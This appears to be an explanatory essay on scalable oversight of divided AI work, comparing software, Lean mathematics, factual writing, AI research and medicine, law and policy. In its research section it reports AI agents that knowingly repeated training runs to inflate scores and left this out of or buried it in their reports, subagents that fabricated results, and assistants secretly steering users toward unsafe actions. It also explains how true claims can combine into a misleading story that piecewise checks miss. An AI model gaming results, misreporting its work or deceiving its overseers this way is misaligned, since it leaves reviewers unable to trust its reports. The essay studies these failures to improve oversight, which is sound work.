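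Tests of the whole system don't depend on how the AI divided it. A test that buys a €12 basket and checks the bank's record would expose the cents error even if the tester didn't know the two modules existed. Starting Linux was this kind of test for the C compiler. Martin and colleagues used another kind of check, in which one AI system examined every command before it ran and another reviewed the whole team's actions. Such monitoring might detect card numbers leaving the shop even if each module looked harmless.

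It therefore seems reasonable to let an AI divide the work if people can specify what the whole system should do and test whether it does. People should write the specification and tests themselves, or at least keep that AI from writing them, so that one misunderstanding does not shape both the system and the checks. When nobody can test the whole, the evidence that the result is right depends partly on how the work was divided, so people have to examine the division as carefully as the pieces. This would often be the case in iterated amplification, because the human expert may have no other way to check the final answer.

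## Does the evidence from software carry over to other fields?

The evidence carries over best to mathematics in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In factual writing and research, reviewers can find every piece sound and still reach the wrong overall judgement. None of the studies described so far tests divided oversight in medicine, law or policy.

### What makes division useful in software

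Five features of software help people who divide it:

- A reviewer can run a piece and see what it does.
- Programmers can write down what one piece may rely on from another.
- A team can test the finished system, for example by buying a €12 basket.
- A team can often undo a mistake by restoring the previous version.
- The overseer could usually write any single piece unaided.

Even software does not always have all five. A shop can refund a double charge, but it cannot undo a leak of card numbers. Scalable oversight is mainly for people who could not do the work themselves, and an overseer who cannot program could not write any of the pieces.

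The table gives a rough judgement of how far other fields share these features.

| | Mathematics in Lean | Factual writing | AI research | Medicine, law and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer run a piece? | Yes, a program checks it | No, but a reviewer can compare a claim with its source | Experiments yes, judgements no | Rarely |
| Can people write down the interfaces? | Completely | Partly, because texts often only imply order and causes | Partly | Partly |
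| Can anyone test the whole? | Yes, if the final statement is right | Only by reading the source | Slowly, with experts | Slowly or not at all |
| Can people undo mistakes? | Yes | Until someone acts on the text | Usually, at a cost | Often not |
| Could the overseer do a piece? | Seldom, but the program makes up for it | Usually, with the source at hand | Only an expert | Only an expert |

### Mathematics that a computer can check

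In Lean, a mathematician or an AI states a theorem and writes its proof, and a program called the kernel checks every step. A long proof uses many smaller results, which work like the contracts in Dafny. The kernel checks every piece and every connection between pieces, which software teams can rarely do.

The longest proof written this way is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents turned a human proof of about 15,000 pages into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Reading those lines full time, at one every two seconds, would take almost 12 years.

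Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents followed the human proof and started from a blueprint that Axiom gave them. The agents therefore did not have to work out how to divide the proof from scratch. The work consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

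The work on the human proof was also divided. About 100 mathematicians wrote it in more than 500 articles, which specialists could read separately, but serious faults survived. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, although it had a gap that a 1,221-page paper closed in 2004. By Huxiu's count, Axiom's agents later found 34 serious logical errors in the published arguments.

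One of these errors was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true, but one claim in the proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom's team worked with two mathematicians to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. Experts had relied on the faulty proof for 40 years. Dividing the work let people write a proof that no one person could have written, but making every piece reliable also required a checker unaffected by fatigue or trust in colleagues.

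People still have to decide whether the final statement means what they intended. *Scientific American* has called this theorem quite simple compared with its proof. It states that every finite simple group belongs to one of three classes or is one of 26 exceptions. But the formal version also needs exact definitions of those classes and exceptions. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) gives such a statement in Lean, written years before anyone had a formal proof. It defines most of the 26 exceptions by listing equations that their elements satisfy.

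Some mistakes in these definitions would show up when the agents tried to prove the theorem. If a typing error removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not prove it. A definition that is too broad is more dangerous. If the definition of one class accidentally covered every finite simple group, the agents could prove the theorem in a few lines, and the kernel would accept the proof. People therefore have to check the definitions especially carefully for anything that makes the theorem too easy.

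They also have to check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn wanted only to write the statement, so he added an axiom (an assumption that needs no proof) that lets Lean accept any claim. This was harmless there, but a finished proof that used such an axiom would prove nothing. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so this check takes very little time.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to check, because it needs only positive whole numbers, addition and powers. A person can read it in a minute. Anthropic also compared its theorem with the one in an established library, which gave further assurance.

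A library for general use needs more human reading, because other people may build on any of its definitions. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes about 16 million lines of Lean that cover a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Tags link each formal statement to the passage that mathematicians already know, so a reader can compare the two one passage at a time.

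Mathematics in Lean is the clearest case of people relying on AI work that they could neither do nor read in full. But Lean requires an exactly stated goal, and few goals outside mathematics can be stated that precisely.

### True claims that add up to a false story

A common way to check a long factual text is to split it into single claims and look up each one in the source. Reviewers need little expertise, and several can work at once without talking to each other.

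This method can fail because a text can mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose customers of an online shop complained about double charges in January, and the shop replaced its payment system in March. An AI writes, "The shop replaced its payment system. Customers complained about double charges." Both sentences are true, but most readers will conclude that the new system caused the problem.

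*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. The researchers started with works of literature and transcripts of television series, each with an accurate long summary. They then used GPT-4o mini to create misleading versions, in which the individual claims are still correct but the overall story is wrong. The benchmark tests whether automatic evaluators can recognise these versions.

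If the misleading texts contain no false claims, as intended, a method that checks each claim only on its own cannot pass this test. Even a reviewer who catches every false claim will approve every misleading text. Splitting the text into smaller claims doesn't help, because the claims mislead only in combination.

A reviewer could also check the order of events at the junctions between pieces, to catch errors that checking each piece alone misses. A text about 50 events contains 1,225 pairs of events, but the reviewer only has to compare the 49 neighbouring pairs. If the complaints came before the new system and the new system came before the refunds, the complaints must have come before the refunds.

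Causes and emphasis are harder to check, because a writer can suggest that one event led to another without making a claim that anyone could look up. Omissions are harder still, because checking the claims in a text won't reveal what is missing. This was also the judges' main problem in Ought's experiment with film reviews.

MontageLie doesn't show how often AI writing misleads people in this way when nobody asks it to. It is also based on stories, where the order of events matters more than in, say, a description of a bridge. But it shows that a high detection rate on single claims is not enough, particularly if the writer might want to deceive.

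### Research: good experiments, poor judgement

AI research agents have already produced reports of this kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train AI models. Each could use 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip used for AI training. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen and in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

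Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain once the researchers accounted for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the repeats in its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

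A simple example shows why this is hard to catch by checking each piece separately. Suppose a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run, typically by about one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A reviewer who repeats the calculation for that run will find nothing wrong, because the run is genuine. The fault is in how the AI chose the run, and only someone who knows about the other nine can see that.

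The reports also described the methods in detail but barely mentioned that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye concluded that the reports "weren't directly untrue" but that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully. Checking each claim against the AI's data would not have been enough.

However, not all of the pieces were sound. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, already seemed to know the human method, so they did not have to invent anything. They still failed to match its results, which suggests that they also have difficulty carrying out an idea.

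*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. The team gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

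The agents did most of the pieces well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. In five cases, a subagent made up or misrepresented a result, but the agent in charge had instructions to double-check and caught the problem each time. The engineering went better than the researchers had expected. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question before the experiment had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

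The agents' overall judgement was much worse. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no solution of this kind could exist. It still had 110 hours left. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had the time and money to do so.

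The agents also received feedback from AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But the reviewers listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, usually responding by adding caveats. A user in recursive reward modeling would have a similar problem if they had ten correct findings about a piece of work and did not know which one should decide the rating.

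The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but neither paper deserved it, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good paper. The human graders had spent months on the same questions and were about as well qualified as anyone could be. Their success in spotting bad research is therefore weak evidence that less knowledgeable people could do the same.

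Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the problems.

Less capable agents had failed on the pieces themselves. *EXP-Bench* tested agents from 2025 on 461 tasks drawn from 51 AI papers. The agents scored 20% to 35% on individual pieces, such as designing an experiment or implementing it correctly, but only 0.5% of complete experiments succeeded. Errors in the pieces are enough to explain this result, because an agent with an independent 27% chance of getting each of four pieces right would get all four right about 0.5% of the time. Comparing this with Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggests that as agents get better at the pieces, more of the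 remaining failures come from judgement. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks.

The judgement problems may not be permanent. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports similar impatience and overconfidence in weak ideas, but in one run an agent beat the solution in a well-regarded published paper. More recent models still fall short in ordinary office and research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

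### Which tasks gain from being split?

Fields are hard to compare because each study uses its own models and methods. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this difficulty by running the same kinds of agent teams on six sets of tasks: financial analysis, web browsing, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line work.

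The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and their results were only collected. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents talked to each other. The fourth had a lead agent, and the other agents also talked to each other. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The researchers tested 260 combinations of task, model and team in all.

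On financial analysis, the best team of agents did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that talked to each other did 9.2% better. On planning, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes. If a single agent succeeded 30% of the time, an 80.8% improvement would raise its success rate to about 54%, and a 70% decline would lower it to 9%.

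The difference makes sense given how the tasks divide. One agent can look up a company's sales while another looks up its debts, and neither needs the other's answer. In the planning game, each move changes which moves are possible next, so an agent that sees only part of the plan lacks information it needs. In software, writing separate functions with clear interfaces resembles the financial tasks, while debugging a complex system is closer to the planning game.

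Checking mattered too. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked results before combining them. This agrees with the earlier calculation, where checking each piece helped much more than splitting did.

Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If this pattern holds, splitting will improve the output on fewer tasks as models get better, and the main reason to split a task will be to make it easier to supervise. The experiment doesn't show whether splitting makes supervision easier, because it measured the agents' performance, not how well people could judge their work. Because the budgets were equal, the experiment may also understate how much division can help in amplification, where a team would get far more computing time than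 a single agent.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by contrast, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide questions where its confidence was low and pass some of the subtasks to people. The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. "People alone" means the most common answer among people who were given the whole question and no help.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Divided |
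|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Difficult science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very difficult exam questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Overall, dividing the questions did worse than either people or the AI alone. On long texts, it scored 25 percentage points higher than people, but no higher than the AI alone. The fact-search questions are the best evidence that division can combine what people and AI know. People received nearly half of the subtasks for these questions, and the result was better than either could achieve alone. These questions also resemble the financial tasks, because someone can look up one fact without knowing the others.

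The result on deception is worse than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports a change of zero percentage points, but the detailed results show that the divided method got none of the 17 questions right. Each question asked whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously, so guessing would have got about half of them right. The combined answers probably did not address that question, since none of the subtasks did.

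Dividing the conversation removed information people needed to answer this kind of question. They could often answer it when they saw the whole conversation. In a larger set of 60 conversations, some with an assistant that was secretly trying to make the user do something unsafe, people's most common answer was right 83% of the time.

Across 306 questions about deception, the model's confidence was also about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. An overseer who checks only the pieces an AI is unsure about would therefore do no better than one who picks pieces at random. These results come from one fairly small model, one way of dividing questions, and people who were not experts. With so few questions of each type, only the largest differences mean much.

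### Medicine, law and policy

Neither comparison includes medical, legal or policy work, so whether the evidence from software transfers to those fields is untested. The five features give some idea of what to expect.

In medicine, some checks can be split into small parts. If an AI recommends ten drugs for a patient, a pharmacist can check each dose and all 45 pairs for harmful interactions. But a combination of three drugs may cause harm even if every pair is safe, and the right dose of one drug may depend on how the others affect the patient's kidneys. Doctors also cannot test the whole plan as a programmer tests a shop's software, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. To reliably detect a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, researchers need roughly 400 patients in each of two groups. They also cannot return patients who do badly to their earlier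 condition, as a programmer can restore an earlier version of the code.

Contracts are more like software in that they define their terms and refer to numbered clauses. A lawyer could check whether an AI has used "delivery date" consistently without judging the whole agreement. But the agreement as a whole may not be tested until years later, when the parties disagree and a court decides what two conflicting clauses mean together. Someone without legal training might find each clause reasonable and not know that the law requires one that is missing.

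In public policy, people may disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose an AI recommends that a city charge people for driving into the centre. Experts could separately check its estimates of traffic, revenue and air pollution. Even if all three were right, the city would still have to consider them together and decide whether cleaner air justifies the cost to night workers who have no bus home.
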